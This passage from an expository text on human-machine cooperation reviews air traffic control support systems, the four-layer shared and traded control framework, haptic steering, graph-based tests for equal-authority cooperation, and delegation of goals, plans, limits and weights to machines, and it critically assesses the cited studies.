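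Cooperating partners share what researchers call a common frame of reference, a common picture of the situation and of each other's aims. Two people build it largely by talking. To save time, each also guesses what the other is thinking, and Guiost and colleagues note that these guesses are sometimes partly wrong. *Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation* studied two radar controllers managing heavy traffic in one sector on a simulator. The researchers analysed the controllers' conversation to specify what a machine acting as the second controller would need.

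A machine can't join in that conversation, so Debernard, Pacaux-Lemoine and others proposed a common work space, an interface on which both partners put their view of the problem. The Valenciennes group built one for the AMANDA project. When a controller identifies a conflict, she creates a "cluster" of the aircraft involved. The cluster shows how close they will come, the strategy for separating them, and the instructions that she or the machine has sent. She can keep it in a side column until she is sure of her diagnosis and then publish it for everyone.

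AMANDA's support system, STAR, cooperates differently at different steps, and Guiost and colleagues describe these with three forms that Kjeld Schmidt distinguished in 1991:

- In augmentative cooperation, agents with the same abilities split up a task that is too big for one of them. Controllers and STAR can all add information to the common work space.
- In debative cooperation, agents with the same abilities work on the same problem and compare their answers. A controller defines a conflict, STAR may add to her description of it, and she decides whether to accept the result.
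- In integrative cooperation, agents with different abilities do different parts of a task. The controller chooses a strategy, and STAR calculates the trajectory that carries it out.

The simulator's conflict alarm never went off at about twice the real traffic load, and Guiost and colleagues report that controllers anticipated conflicts better and had a lower workload. The absence of alarms is encouraging, but the controllers might have avoided them without STAR too.

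### Whole tasks or single functions

In SPECTRA, the controller handed over a whole conflict, from working out a solution to returning the plane to its course. In AMANDA, the controller first describes the conflict and then hands over only a narrowly defined function within it, such as sending the instructions for a particular manoeuvre.

Allocating whole tasks works only if both partners divide the traffic into tasks in the same way. Suppose three planes are converging. The controller sees one problem and plans to turn the first plane, which would keep all three apart. SAINTEX, which can only resolve conflicts between pairs, treats the first and second planes as one task and the second and third as another. If the second task goes to SAINTEX, it may turn the second plane and spoil her plan. In the second SPECTRA experiment, controllers sometimes had difficulty resolving conflicts because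 their strategies were at odds with the system's.

Explicitly delegating a function requires less agreement. The controller puts all three planes in one cluster and enters her strategy, and STAR calculates the details. STAR does not need to arrive at the same breakdown on its own, because she supplies it. Entering it in a form that STAR can use still takes her time. The two projects also used different software and interfaces, so their results can't be used to determine how much of any improvement came from delegation.

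Delegation also changes the level at which the machine decides. SAINTEX worked beside the radar controller and chose its own solutions. With STAR, the controller's strategy sets the aim of the calculation, so STAR is a level below her on the goal criterion. Guiost and colleagues reserve strategic choices for people to avoid conflicts between the two decision makers. In this case, the designers improved cooperation partly by limiting what the machine decides.

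### One supervisor or a team of three

Researchers later applied the same ideas to factories. In *Designing intelligent manufacturing systems through Human-Machine Cooperation principles*, Pacaux-Lemoine, Trentesaux and colleagues (2017) were concerned that some manufacturing processes have become so autonomous that people do not know what is running, although they may still have to free products from a deadlock. In a first experiment in the HUMANISM project, one person was in charge of a factory cell and had to keep dividing her attention between several screens. Pacaux-Lemoine, Berdal and colleagues concluded from the experiment that designers needed to specify the cooperation between supervisor and cell more clearly.

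Habib and colleagues therefore compared one person with a team. In the first condition, 20 students each ran the production and logistics tasks alone. Data from three more students were unusable. Production meant completing the plan while staying under the power limit, and logistics meant using the two mobile robots to supply the other robots. In the second condition, 24 other students worked in teams of three. One ran production, one ran logistics, and the third watched and wrote comments on how the other two were doing. Everyone had a half-hour tutorial and 15 minutes of practice before a ten-minute test.

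The table gives the averages. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the way of organising the work had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | One person | Team of three | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products finished | 6.80 | 7.04 | 0.27 |
| Overall score | 17,200 | 17,600 | 0.44 |
| Energy used (kWh) | 22,000 | 21,300 | 0.26 |
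| Energy used above the limit (kWh) | 624 | 418 | 0.11 |
| Overall workload (TLX, out of 100) | 65.9 | 64.1 | 0.34 |
| Time pressure (weighted, out of 500) | 246.5 | 190.0 | 0.07 |
| Physical demand (weighted, out of 500) | 8.5 | 43.8 | 0.03 |
| Feeling of control over the shuttles (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 4.83 | 0.049 |

Three people finished hardly more products than one. Energy use above the limit fell by about a third, but the reduction varied so much between participants that it could easily be due to chance. Teams felt somewhat less time pressure. They rated the work as more physically demanding, although Habib and colleagues state the opposite in their abstract. Both ratings are very low for a scale that goes up to 500.

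Habib and colleagues interpret the last row as an improvement in the participants' know-how-to-cooperate, but the evidence for this is weak. This was the only significant result among 11 questions about cooperation, and with that many questions, one may well reach significance by chance. The p-values for these questions also appear to be one-sided, since they approach 1 where the teams gave lower ratings. A two-sided test would give about 0.10 for this result. For this question, participants rated how far they felt in control of the shuttles, which is not the same as being able to model a partner or manage interference. Someone with only one task may feel more in control simply because she has more time to watch.

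Poor cooperation among the participants may have limited what the teams achieved. Habib and colleagues noticed that some students communicated little, which disrupted discussion and led team members to help each other less. The students had practised the tasks for 15 minutes, whereas the controllers who cooperated smoothly when they first met had years of training in complementary roles.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of separating the levels of decision, because team size and the division of tasks changed together. Any benefit might come from having more people, from giving each person only one task, or from the third person's comments. The workstations also changed, since each of the two operators in a team had a separate one with an overhead view of the cell. The 24 results from the teams are also not independent, because teammates affected each other's results.

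The tasks also match the levels only loosely. The production supervisor works at the tactical level, but the person in charge of logistics moves between levels whenever she switches from the map to the joystick. To isolate the effect of levels, researchers would have to keep the team at two people and change only how they divide the work. In some teams, one person would choose the mobile robots' destinations and reschedule production while the other steered them. In the others, each person would make both kinds of decision for half of the cell.

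## The four-layer framework of shared and cooperative control

An experimenter who wants to separate the effect of levels from the effect of team size has to record who decides what at each level and when that changes. By the late 2010s, researchers had a confusing number of terms for such arrangements, including shared control, cooperative control, adaptive automation and human-machine cooperation. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) tried to fit them into one framework in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*. They came from groups in Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and France that had each worked on some of these ideas. The tip of the spear in the title stands for shared control, where decisions take effect in the physical world, and the shaft stands for cooperation at the higher layers.

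### Carrying a table

The main example is a person carrying a small table without dropping it. She controls the table because she can influence its movement strongly enough to get the result she prefers. When a second person helps carry it, both influence the movement, so they share control. If a simple wagon replaces the second person, it takes some of the weight but controls nothing. If the wagon is a robot that senses obstacles and tries to avoid them, the person and the robot share control.

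Now a third person watches and calls out "turn around" or "you first". Flemisch and colleagues place the two carriers at the operational layer and the third person at the tactical layer. If the three are taking the table to a bus so they can all travel to another city, they may have discussed beforehand why and how to move it, and that discussion belongs to the strategic layer.

It is less clear whether the third person controls the table. If the carriers always obey, one could say that all three share control, although soldiers would call this "command and control". Engineers mostly reserve "shared control" for physical control, so Flemisch and colleagues ask anyone who uses it for spoken instructions to say so. The third person's rank is clearer. Under the goal criterion, she makes the higher decisions because she chooses the manoeuvres that the carriers perform, even if she never touches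 the table.

The fourth layer is for communication about the cooperation itself, such as an agreement that whoever is walking backwards decides when to rest. Flemisch and colleagues call it "cooperational", or meta-cooperation, and relate it to know-how-to-cooperate. They draw it across the other three layers because partners may need to settle who does what at any of them. Partners who know each other well may need little of this communication. In one example from Flemisch and colleagues, a person hands operational tasks to a machine without checking, because she trusts it, but still follows explicit rules when dividing tactical and strategic tasks. The machine is still learning to cooperate and can't yet divide tasks itself.

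Some decisions in this fourth layer rank above the decisions they concern. An agreement about who steers limits what each partner may do, so it ranks above the steering by the goal criterion. A remark such as "I can't see my feet" also belongs to the fourth layer, but it sets no aim or limit for anyone.

### Sharing and trading at each layer

The framework relies on a distinction that Sheridan and Verplank drew in 1978. Human and computer share control when both are active at the same time, and trade control when they are active at different times. Flemisch and colleagues apply this distinction to each layer separately. For example, a driver and a car could share control of the steering and trade control of overtaking decisions, while the driver alone chooses the route.

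Sharing and trading can also occur together at one layer, as in H-Mode, a design for automated vehicles modelled on a rider and a horse. The rider can tighten the reins to direct the horse closely or loosen them to leave more to the horse. H-Mode has three settings, which correspond roughly to levels on SAE's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

| Setting | Human control | Machine control | Similar SAE level |
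|---|---|---|---|
| Tight Rein | about 80% | about 20% | 1 |
| Loose Rein | about 20% | about 80% | 2 |
| Secured Rein | 0% | 100% | 3 or 4 |

In Tight Rein and Loose Rein, driver and car share control continuously. When the driver switches between the two, driver and car trade one division of control for another. In Secured Rein, the driver has handed over control completely. The driver's share of control can sensibly be given as a percentage only for a particular layer, since a driver who contributes 20% of the steering may still choose the whole route.

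Flemisch and colleagues also show how the arrangement can change at several layers at once. They compare two moments:

| Layer | First moment | Second moment |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Human has influence but not control | Human controls, and the machine is out of the loop |
| Tactical | Human has influence but not control | Human still has only influence |
| Operational | Human and machine share control | They share control in a different proportion |

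Suppose a car is following a route it chose while the driver helps to steer, and she then enters her own route. She has taken over the strategic layer, but the car still chooses the lanes and both still steer. Asking only whether she has "taken control of the car" would leave out most of this division of control.

### Haptic shared control

*A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to share steering. In one of them, input-mixing shared control, a computer blends the driver's steering command with its own and sends the result to the tyres. The driver might turn the wheel ten degrees and get the effect of seven. She can't feel what the computer contributed unless the designers add feedback, and the computer determines the final steering command.

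In haptic shared control, the machine applies a force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. Both forces determine the wheel's position, so the driver and the machine immediately affect each other. If the car pulls towards the left of the lane, the driver can let it or push back. Designers can choose how stiffly the machine holds the angle it has calculated. The stiffer the setting, the harder the driver must push to overrule the machine.

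The same method works with other controls. Adaptive cruise control regulates the distance to the car ahead. A haptic accelerator pedal uses the same sensors but turns that distance into a force under the driver's foot, and the driver still sets the speed. In the RIO system for orthopaedic surgery, the surgeon moves the robotic arm by hand and feels resistance only if the tool starts to leave the planned area.

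Wada describes a way to determine from the forces who is leading at a given moment. For each partner, one calculates

w = average of (τ × v) over a short time window

where τ is the torque that the partner applies to the steering wheel and v is the car's sideways speed. The value is positive if the partner pushes in the direction the car is moving, and negative if the partner pushes against it.

Suppose the car is moving left at 0.4 metres per second, with the driver pushing left with 2 newton-metres and the assistance system pushing right with 1. The driver's value is 0.8 and the system's is −0.4, so the driver is leading and the system is resisting. If both values are positive, the driver is leading and the system agrees. Wada ignores values close to zero because they may be sensor noise. When the system's value is positive and the driver's is negative, the system is leading, but it is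 hard to tell whether the driver objects, because a relaxed arm resting on the wheel presumably resists a little too.

These values can change within seconds, whereas an 80/20 division is a system setting. A driver in Tight Rein who relaxes her grip may briefly be following the car. The method also works only at the operational layer, because it needs two forces acting on one object.

### Can sharing prevent the problems of trading?

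Researchers hope that haptic shared control will help with the slow takeovers described earlier. Flemisch and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the driver regaining awareness of the situation, and only part to moving her hands and feet back. A driver who has held the wheel throughout does not need to move her hands back, and the forces on it have let her feel what the car is doing.

The driver can't learn from the forces on the wheel about something the car hasn't detected. If its sensors miss a stationary vehicle, the car steers towards it and the wheel feels normal. The driver will then notice the vehicle only by watching the road, which holding the wheel may encourage but doesn't guarantee.

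Abbink and colleagues concede that "solid evidence" for an advantage of shared control over traded control is lacking. Researchers usually compared shared control with manual control, and only on the task they had designed the system for, so the tests did not reveal its limits. Abbink and colleagues call this approach "rather self-confirming", including in their own work, and want systems tested beyond what they were designed to handle.

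One reported comparison took place in real traffic, on busy expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Drivers tried the haptic pedal and an adaptive cruise control that they had to switch off and on again whenever their speed fell below 40 mph. They also had to do any sharp braking themselves. They preferred the haptic pedal to both the cruise control and ordinary driving, mainly because all the switching annoyed them. This is a good argument against trading control every few minutes, but a preference formed in heavy traffic is weak evidence about safety or about driving on an empty road.

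Abbink and colleagues don't recommend sharing control everywhere. Trading control may be better if the machine can reliably detect when it needs help and ask early enough, because the person can then safely attend to something else. Sharing should be most useful where conditions can quickly change in ways the designers didn't foresee. This leaves much room for disagreement, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) still treated the choice as a matter for debate.

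### Sharing decisions above the operational layer

Abbink and colleagues define shared control as a human and a robot interacting at the same time in a cycle of perception and action, on a task that either could do alone under ideal conditions. Together they arrive at a plan, decision or action that may differ from what either would have produced alone. The definition does not require a physical control such as a steering wheel, so it can also apply at the tactical and strategic layers.

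For example, a person with severe paralysis may control a wheelchair through brain signals, with the wheelchair helping to decide when to turn. It must signal its choice early enough for her to overrule it. In a car, the indicator lever could become harder to move when a lane change would be a mistake. For the strategic layer, Abbink and colleagues suggest a joystick that selects between routes and moves more easily towards those that suit the driver's needs.

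A force can convey that one choice is worse than another, but not why. Abbink and colleagues would add a display or sound to explain a stiff indicator, for instance by showing a car in the next lane. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to convey the richer messages of the strategic level through touch.

Their definition excludes decision support systems, on the grounds that these help only with perception. This exclusion is hard to apply at the upper layers. A screen that ranks three routes would count as decision support, while a joystick that resists the two lower-ranked routes would count as shared control, although both give the driver the same advice. The joystick acts on her hand as she chooses, but she can ignore a gentle force as easily as a ranking.

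"At the same time" also becomes vague for slower decisions. Two people carrying a table push it simultaneously, but two people planning a route usually take turns speaking, so they trade the decision from one sentence to the next while sharing it over the whole conversation. At the upper layers, it is more useful to ask whether both partners contributed to the result than whether they acted at the same instant.

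### Is supervisory control a form of traded control?

Flemisch and colleagues call supervisory control "a special form of traded control, which can happen on any of the layers". To explain this, they divide each partner's activity at a layer into perception, cognition and response. In shared control, both partners respond. A supervisor perceives and thinks but doesn't respond until she takes control from the machine, for example when she notices a danger.

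Flemisch and colleagues' diagram of supervisory control is harder to reconcile with trading. It shows a person who is fully involved at the strategic layer but only perceives and thinks, to a limited extent, at the two lower layers. While all goes well, she decides where to go and the car drives there, so both are active at the same time at different layers instead of taking turns. Flemisch and colleagues chose this form as their example but add that supervisory control can take others.

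Sheridan's nested loops have the same structure, with the computer in the inner loop and the operator in the outer one. This isn't trading by the 1978 definition, because the operator and computer are both active, and it isn't sharing in the usual sense, because they are working on different tasks. Abbink and colleagues quote a 1989 definition by Sheridan in which a person shares control by supervising some variables while directly controlling others. For example, a driver using cruise control supervises the speed and steers by hand.

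A person can also supervise a machine without ever being able to take its place, so supervision doesn't require trading control. Before a joint replacement with the ROBODOC system, the surgeon selects an implant and decides where it should go. The robot then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon monitors it. The surgeon can intervene by aborting the process, but doesn't do any of the milling. The controllers of a distant spacecraft couldn't take over its stabilising loop because of the communication delay. In the Valenciennes cell, the supervisor never routes a product herself.

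Conversely, two people who take turns driving trade control, but if one sleeps while the other drives, neither supervises the other. Trading control is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for supervisory control.

Flemisch and colleagues are right in a looser sense of "trade". Abbink and colleagues list "traded control between task levels", in which the human hands goals to a robot that performs the lower-level tasks. All supervisory control involves this kind of delegation, but delegation doesn't require the person to have done the lower-level tasks before or to take them back later. Elsewhere in the same paper, traded control means that the person temporarily leaves the loop and then returns, which is the sense that suits a car with an inattentive driver.

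The two readings describe different parts of a supervisor's work. Sheridan's loops explain what she does most of the time. A designer using them will ask whether the machine can interpret her goals and report its progress in a form she can use. The traded-control reading describes what happens when she takes over a lower layer by hand. Here the designer will focus on the handover, including how much warning she gets and how long she needs to understand the situation.

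Intervening, one of the supervisor's five roles, involves a trade of control only when she takes over by hand. A Tesla remote operator trades operational control with the car when she takes the wheel, but not when she changes its destination, because the car keeps driving itself. Supervisory control is more accurately described as dividing decisions between layers, often with an option to trade control at the lower ones.

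Flemisch's later work is closer to this view. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger et al., 2024) describes a supervisor as someone "on the loop" who sets goals, parameters and guidelines and can change the system's objectives or intervene if it deviates from them. Under this description, she may keep her role without ever taking over the machine's task.

### What the framework can do

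The framework describes a design space, the set of arrangements a designer can choose from. If each of the three task layers can belong to the human alone, belong to the machine alone, be shared or be traded, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements, before counting different proportions, stages or rules for switching. The framework helps designers notice options they had overlooked, and it helps researchers see that two experiments on "shared control" may have studied different things.

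The framework doesn't predict which of the 64 arrangements will be safest or easiest to use. Pacaux-Lemoine and Flemisch (2019), in *Towards symbiotic and cooperative automation, autonomy in human-machine systems*, call the layers "the beginning of a framework" and state that their aim was a shared vocabulary. That vocabulary is also unfinished, since the 2019 framework paper mentions yet another use of "vertical" and "horizontal", in which vertical cooperation is between one human and one machine and horizontal cooperation is between several human-machine systems.

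Flemisch and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that shared control is cooperation at the control layer (which they also call the operational layer). Taken literally, this conflicts with their remark that partners can share control without enough cooperation. For example, a driver and a lane-keeping system that steer against each other both act on the wheel at once, but neither makes the other's work easier.

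The conflict is smaller if cooperation comes in degrees. Flemisch and colleagues treat it as a cluster concept, like Wittgenstein's "game", which has typical features but no strict definition. The features include compatible goals, predictability in both directions and a way to settle disagreements. On this view, the driver and the lane-keeping system cooperate, but badly. But this also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because almost any example of shared control will have some of the features.

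The 2024 paper extends the framework by classifying automation, including AI, by layer as well as by degree. It calls any such machine partner a "co-system". The three task layers and the layer for cooperation stay the same whether or not the co-system uses AI.

The extension also adds modes, the states of the whole system that a user experiences, and transitions between them. This raises a problem that the earlier framework left aside. Each new combination of layers and proportions is another mode the user may have to recognise, and people can tell only a limited number apart. If a driver believes the car is choosing the lanes when it is only holding the current one, she may wait for it to avoid an obstacle that it will hit. Flemisch and colleagues therefore advise against offering every arrangement that is technically possible, and H-Mode offers three.

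In their 2019 paper, Flemisch and colleagues argue that shared control needs support from cooperation at the tactical and strategic layers to be "truly effective". Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of drivers the same haptic steering and letting only one group also agree on manoeuvres with the car. If that group did no better, even when the car met situations it was not designed for, this support would matter less than they believe.

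## Testing whether human and machine cooperate at a given layer

To run that experiment, researchers would have to make sure that the drivers in one group agreed on manoeuvres with the car rather than just giving it orders. Engineers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have developed a test for this. They draw the person, the machine and whatever connects them as a network of points and arrows, then check whether each partner can influence the other at the layer in question.

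### The butterfly model

The network comes from the butterfly model, which Rothfuß, Wörner and colleagues (2020) published in *A Study on Human-Machine Cooperation on Decision Level* and named after the shape of its diagram. The model gives each partner four levels, which Rothfuß (2022) explains in *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* using the example of driving.

| Level | What it settles | Example |
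|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Which subtasks are possible | Turning left, going straight on, overtaking |
| Decision | Which subtask to carry out | Turning left, because it is quicker |
| Trajectory | The path for that subtask | A curve through the junction that keeps clear of other cars |
| Action | How to follow the path | Turning the wheel |

Each level's result becomes a requirement for the level below, and success or failure at a lower level can feed back up. If a driver has decided to turn left but finds no safe path through the junction, she has to choose another manoeuvre.

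The four levels only roughly match the strategic, tactical and operational levels. The destination is a strategic choice made outside the four levels and given to the decomposition level as its goal. The decomposition level doesn't choose a manoeuvre, but it still ranks above the decision level by the goal criterion because it limits the options. The trajectory level separates planning a path from following it.

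The model makes no assumption about which partner has more authority at any level. Rothfuß wanted to study what he calls "emancipated" cooperation (more plainly, equal-authority cooperation), in which human and machine have an equal right to act. He argues that each partner may have information the other lacks. A car that exchanges data with other cars may have information about a traffic jam ahead, while the driver may see a cyclist that a blocked sensor missed. If one partner always overrules the other, some of this information goes unused. Equal authority in his sense still allows the human to switch the machine off.

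Rothfuß points out that earlier layered models lack evidence that their layers exist. His own model has the same weakness, since he designed it to classify engineering work and not to describe how people think.

### From levels to a graph

In *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning*, Schneider, Varga and Hohmann turned the butterfly model into a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each level of each agent is a node, for a total of eight. The system both agents act on, such as a vehicle, is another node, as is each additional interface, such as a tablet. An arrow shows that energy or information flows from one node to another. Arrows can't skip a level, so a driver's chosen manoeuvre can affect the steering wheel only through her trajectory and action nodes.

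Let Hₖ be the human's node at layer k, and Mₖ the matching node of the machine. Equal-authority cooperation at that layer requires a closed path:

Hₖ → … → Mₖ → … → Hₖ

The dots stand for any nodes in between. A path must run from the human's level to the machine's level at the same layer, and back again. A leader-follower structure lacks one half of this path. If the human leads, her aim shapes the machine's, but the machine's aim does not shape hers.

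Haptic steering passes the test at the action layer, where both halves of the closed path, from human to machine and back, run through the steering wheel. In other systems, the two halves may use different channels. Two partners carrying an object could also communicate their intended trajectories through it. The closed path for the trajectory layer would then run down through the action nodes on one side, across the object, and up again on the other side.

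Schneider, Varga and Hohmann also require the whole graph to be strongly connected, meaning that one can get from any node to any other by following the arrows. A closed path requires only that the two nodes at the layer can reach each other. Suppose a driver and a car agree on a turn through a tablet, and the car then drives by itself without sending anything back to the decision level. The graph isn't strongly connected, but the driver and the car could still change each other's choice of turn.

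Deciding which arrows to draw is harder. In haptic steering, a closed path already exists at the action layer. If each partner also had arrows in both directions between its action and trajectory nodes, there would be a closed path at the trajectory layer too. The machine has the upward arrow if it plans a different path when the driver pushes against it. A lane-keeping system that always aims for the centre of the lane has no such arrow. An engineer can check this in the software, but it is much harder to check whether the driver has changed her intended path or is only letting the wheel move.

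### Six earlier systems

Schneider, Varga and Hohmann drew graphs for six systems from papers published between 2018 and 2022. In four of them, the path closed at the action layer:

- Marcano and colleagues (2020) described haptic steering, where the path runs through the steering wheel.
- Varga and colleagues (2020) had a person operate a working arm on a vehicle while the automation drove the vehicle.
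- Huang and colleagues (2022) designed a car that corrects the driver's steering if her driving becomes unsafe.
- Losey and O'Malley (2018) built a robot whose planned path a person can bend by pushing on it.

In 2020, Rothfuß and colleagues studied a system in which a driver and an automated car cooperated at the decision layer. They used a tablet to agree whether to turn left, turn right or go straight on at a junction. The car then planned the path and drove it alone.

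None of the six closed the path at the trajectory layer. In the vehicle with the working arm, the automation estimates its own trajectory from the person's control movements, so the person leads. Huang's car bases its corrections on a safe area and does not account for the driver's intended trajectory, so car and driver will probably work against each other during corrections. With Losey and O'Malley's robot, the person leads while she pushes and the robot leads when she stops, which the four-layer framework would call trading control of the trajectory.

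The sixth system, by Benloucif and colleagues (2019), comes closest to an exception. It rates the driver's attentiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. At either end of the scale, one partner determines the path, and in between, the car combines its own path with the driver's. The automation controls how much each path counts, so the result isn't really a compromise. If the car wrongly rates a driver as distracted, the driver can't correct the rating at the trajectory layer.

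The same institute had already tried to close the path at this layer, with a planner that is not among the six. *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories* (2022) describes this planner, which was developed for a robot that accompanies hospital patients to examination rooms. The patient and robot repeatedly negotiate the next part of the route.

### Moving a heavy object

Schneider, Varga and Hohmann then simulated a human and a robot arm moving a 100-kilogram object together. The robot carries the weight, and both partners push the object horizontally towards a target position. Each partner chooses its forces to keep both the distance from its own target and the effort that both partners make small. The simulated human counts effort more heavily and distance less heavily than the robot does, so that the robot does more of the work. The forces follow from a Nash equilibrium,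 in which neither partner could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

If the human and the robot have the same target, they push the object there and stop pushing. In the next simulation, the human's target was 5 metres along one direction and the robot's was 10. The object came to rest between the two, closer to the robot's target, but the partners kept pushing against each other with about 10.7 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. In the other direction, where their targets were 2 metres apart, the opposing forces were about 4.3 newtons. Both results are a little over 2 newtons for each metre between the targets. These opposing forces do not move the object, and they continue for as long as the partners hold it.

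To remove them, the partners have to agree on a target, which requires cooperation at the trajectory layer. In the simulation, each partner gradually moves its target towards the other's:

dwᵢ/dt = −a(wᵢ − ŵⱼ)

Here wᵢ is a partner's own target, ŵⱼ is its estimate of the other partner's target, and a is a gain that determines how quickly the partner shifts its target toward that estimate. Both partners had a gain of 0.12. If the estimates are exact, the gap between the targets halves about every three seconds, and both targets converge on the midpoint at 7.5 metres. The object comes to rest there and the opposing forces disappear.

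Opposing forces can also disappear even when the human and robot don't have equal authority. In a leader-follower simulation, the robot estimated the human's target from how she pushed and adopted it. The targets matched after about 20 seconds, and the object settled at the human's target of 5 metres after about 25. The forces at the end look the same as in an agreement between equals, so telling the two apart requires knowing whose target moved.

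In a hypothetical example, a person and a robot are sliding a cabinet along a wall. The person wants it 1.0 metres from the corner, and the robot's target is 0.4 metres. With equal gains, each partner closes a quarter of the gap between the targets at every step, but when the human leads, only the robot does.

| Step | Equal gains: person | Equal gains: robot | Human leader: person | Human leader: robot |
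|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.550 | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.625 | 1.000 | 0.663 |
| Eventually | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The gains don't have to be equal. If the person closes a fraction h of the gap at each step and the robot a fraction m, they end up at

(m × person's target + h × robot's target) / (h + m)

If the robot closes 24% of the gap at each step and the person only 1%, they will put the cabinet about 0.98 metres from the corner, almost exactly where the person wanted it. The path is still closed, because the robot's target moved the person's by 2 centimetres. If h falls to zero, the path opens and the person is the leader. Influence comes in degrees, but the test has only two outcomes, so a closed path doesn't show that either partner has enough influence.

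Compromise also makes sense only if the middle option is acceptable. If a driver plans to pass a tree on the left and the car plans to pass it on the right, the average of the two paths leads into the tree. Decisions between separate options, such as left or right, can't be averaged, so one partner has to give way. Rothfuß models this either as a negotiation, in which each partner gradually lowers the benefit it will accept, or as a war of attrition, a game in which holding out carries a penalty and each partner must decide how long to do it.

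### Three ways to communicate a target

The partners can agree only if each has some information about the other's target. Schneider, Varga and Hohmann compared three routes for it, using the targets of 5 and 10 metres:

| How the robot learns the human's target | How the human learns the robot's target | Agreed position |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interface | Separate interface | 7.50 m |
| Separate interface | Robot's forces on the object | 7.40 m |
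| Human's forces on the object | Robot's forces on the object | 7.32 m |

A separate interface might be a tablet or a second joystick. To learn the other's target from forces, a partner starts with a guess and calculates how hard the other would push if the guess were right. It compares this with the force it feels and corrects the guess. In the simulation, the estimates became accurate within about ten seconds. But the partners were adjusting their targets before then, so the early errors affected where the targets met. The largest difference was 18 centimetres, small compared with the original disagreement of 5 metres.

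All three routes contain a closed path, so the test can't help a designer choose between them. Abbink and colleagues had recommended communicating as directly as possible within a layer, which favours the separate interface. Schneider, Varga and Hohmann object that entering a target on a tablet is an extra task that may slow the person down or cause errors while she is moving the object. They add that people often plan a movement and carry it out in one go, so they may find it hard to describe the path they want.

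The second objection also applies to the graph. If a person doesn't plan a path separately from following it, her trajectory and action nodes may not correspond to separate parts of her behaviour. The graph could still usefully describe the machine, whose planner and controller may well be separate programs.

Learning a target from forces avoids the extra task but requires knowing a lot about the partner. The simulation gave each partner the exact weights that the other placed on distance and effort. Without them, a light push is ambiguous, because the person may be nearly satisfied with the robot's target or may be too weak to push harder. This could matter for a device that helps frail people stand up from bed. *Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid* (Schneider, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied such a device and compared an agreement process with a method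 in which the user bends the device's path by pushing on it. Users needed less effort to communicate their desired path through the agreement process, but these users were also simulated.

The main weakness of this evidence is the simulated human, which gives way according to a fixed formula that Schneider, Varga and Hohmann took from the theory of networked systems, not from observations of people. They acknowledge that people may behave differently and that someone who disliked the agreed position would probably keep pushing. The simulation shows that two programs built to compromise can reach an agreement by any of the three routes, but it can't show that a person and a robot would.

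Rothfuß tested cooperation at the decision layer with people, using an automated car in a driving simulator and a remotely operated search-and-rescue robot. He reports first evidence that equal-authority cooperation improved both performance and people's opinion of the system. But a choice between a few turns is much easier to communicate than a path, so these results may not carry over to the trajectory layer.

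### A supervisor who gets only status reports

Suppose a supervisor sends a mobile robot to a point on a map and receives only status reports, such as "on the way", "arrived" or "blocked". She is in a control loop because she can respond to a report with a new order, such as sending the robot somewhere else if it is blocked.

Schneider, Varga and Hohmann test for cooperation by following what happens to each partner's aim. If every signal counted as an arrow, almost any machine with a display would qualify as equal-authority cooperation, including the robot that reports "blocked" to its supervisor. They found no cooperation at the trajectory layer in Huang's car, for example, because the driver's intended path never entered the car's calculations. By the same standard, "blocked" tells the supervisor about an obstacle but doesn't propose another destination. Only her aim is passed on, so the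 layer where she chooses destinations has a leader-follower structure. The robot may not even have an aim of its own at that layer, in which case there is no Mₖ for the path to pass through.

The robot plans its route and drives without her, so there is no closed path at the lower layers either. Supervisory control can therefore work as intended and still fail the test at every layer. Designers often want this, because a worker who sends a robot away from a colleague doesn't want it to negotiate.

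A missing path is a disadvantage if the robot has information that should change the order. Suppose its software can predict that two robots will block each other at the chosen delivery point. To close the path, the robot would have to propose another point, and the supervisor would have to be able to see the proposal and be willing to change her order because of it. A closed path is necessary for equal authority but doesn't guarantee it, because she might still have the right to refuse every proposal.

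To find out how much the robot influenced the supervisor, one would have to record how often its proposals changed her orders. Even a high number would be ambiguous, because she might be accepting proposals without checking them.

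## How a higher-level decision binds the level below

A supervisor who sends a mobile robot to a point on a map decides only where it will stop. She could also have drawn the route, closed one aisle, or asked for the trip that uses the least battery. Each of these orders would have let her decide a different part of the trip.

### Four kinds of instruction

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller starts from how people delegate to other people. He wanted to let one person direct several unmanned military vehicles while busy with something else, such as exploring a building. For each kind of instruction, he states what the subordinate must do in return.

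| Kind | What the supervisor gives | What the machine has to do | Example in a factory cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A state to reach | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't | Finish nine products |
| Plan | Actions to perform | Follow them whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | Make the T products first, then the L products |
| Limit | Actions or states to avoid | Avoid them, or report that it can't | Use no more than 11 kWh |
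| Weights | The relative value of competing aims | Get the highest total value | Count each kWh as half a product lost |

Miller adds "stipulations", actions or states that the machine's plan must include, such as a meeting point for several aircraft. A stipulation works like a limit because it rules out every plan that lacks the required action or state.

These duties lead to different failures. A machine given a goal has to try something else if its first attempt fails. A machine given a plan can do everything the supervisor asked and still not produce the result she wanted. A machine given weights never has to report that it can't comply, because some option always scores highest, even if every option is bad.

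The everyday names can be misleading. The manager's "production plan" in Valenciennes is a goal in this sense, because it sets how many L, T and I products to make but not how to make them. When the supervisor weakens a robot's field, she changes a weight.

### What each kind can achieve

An earlier section described a decision as choosing the best option from a permitted set. Engineers often write this as minimizing a cost:

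choose u in U(θ) to minimize J(u; θ)

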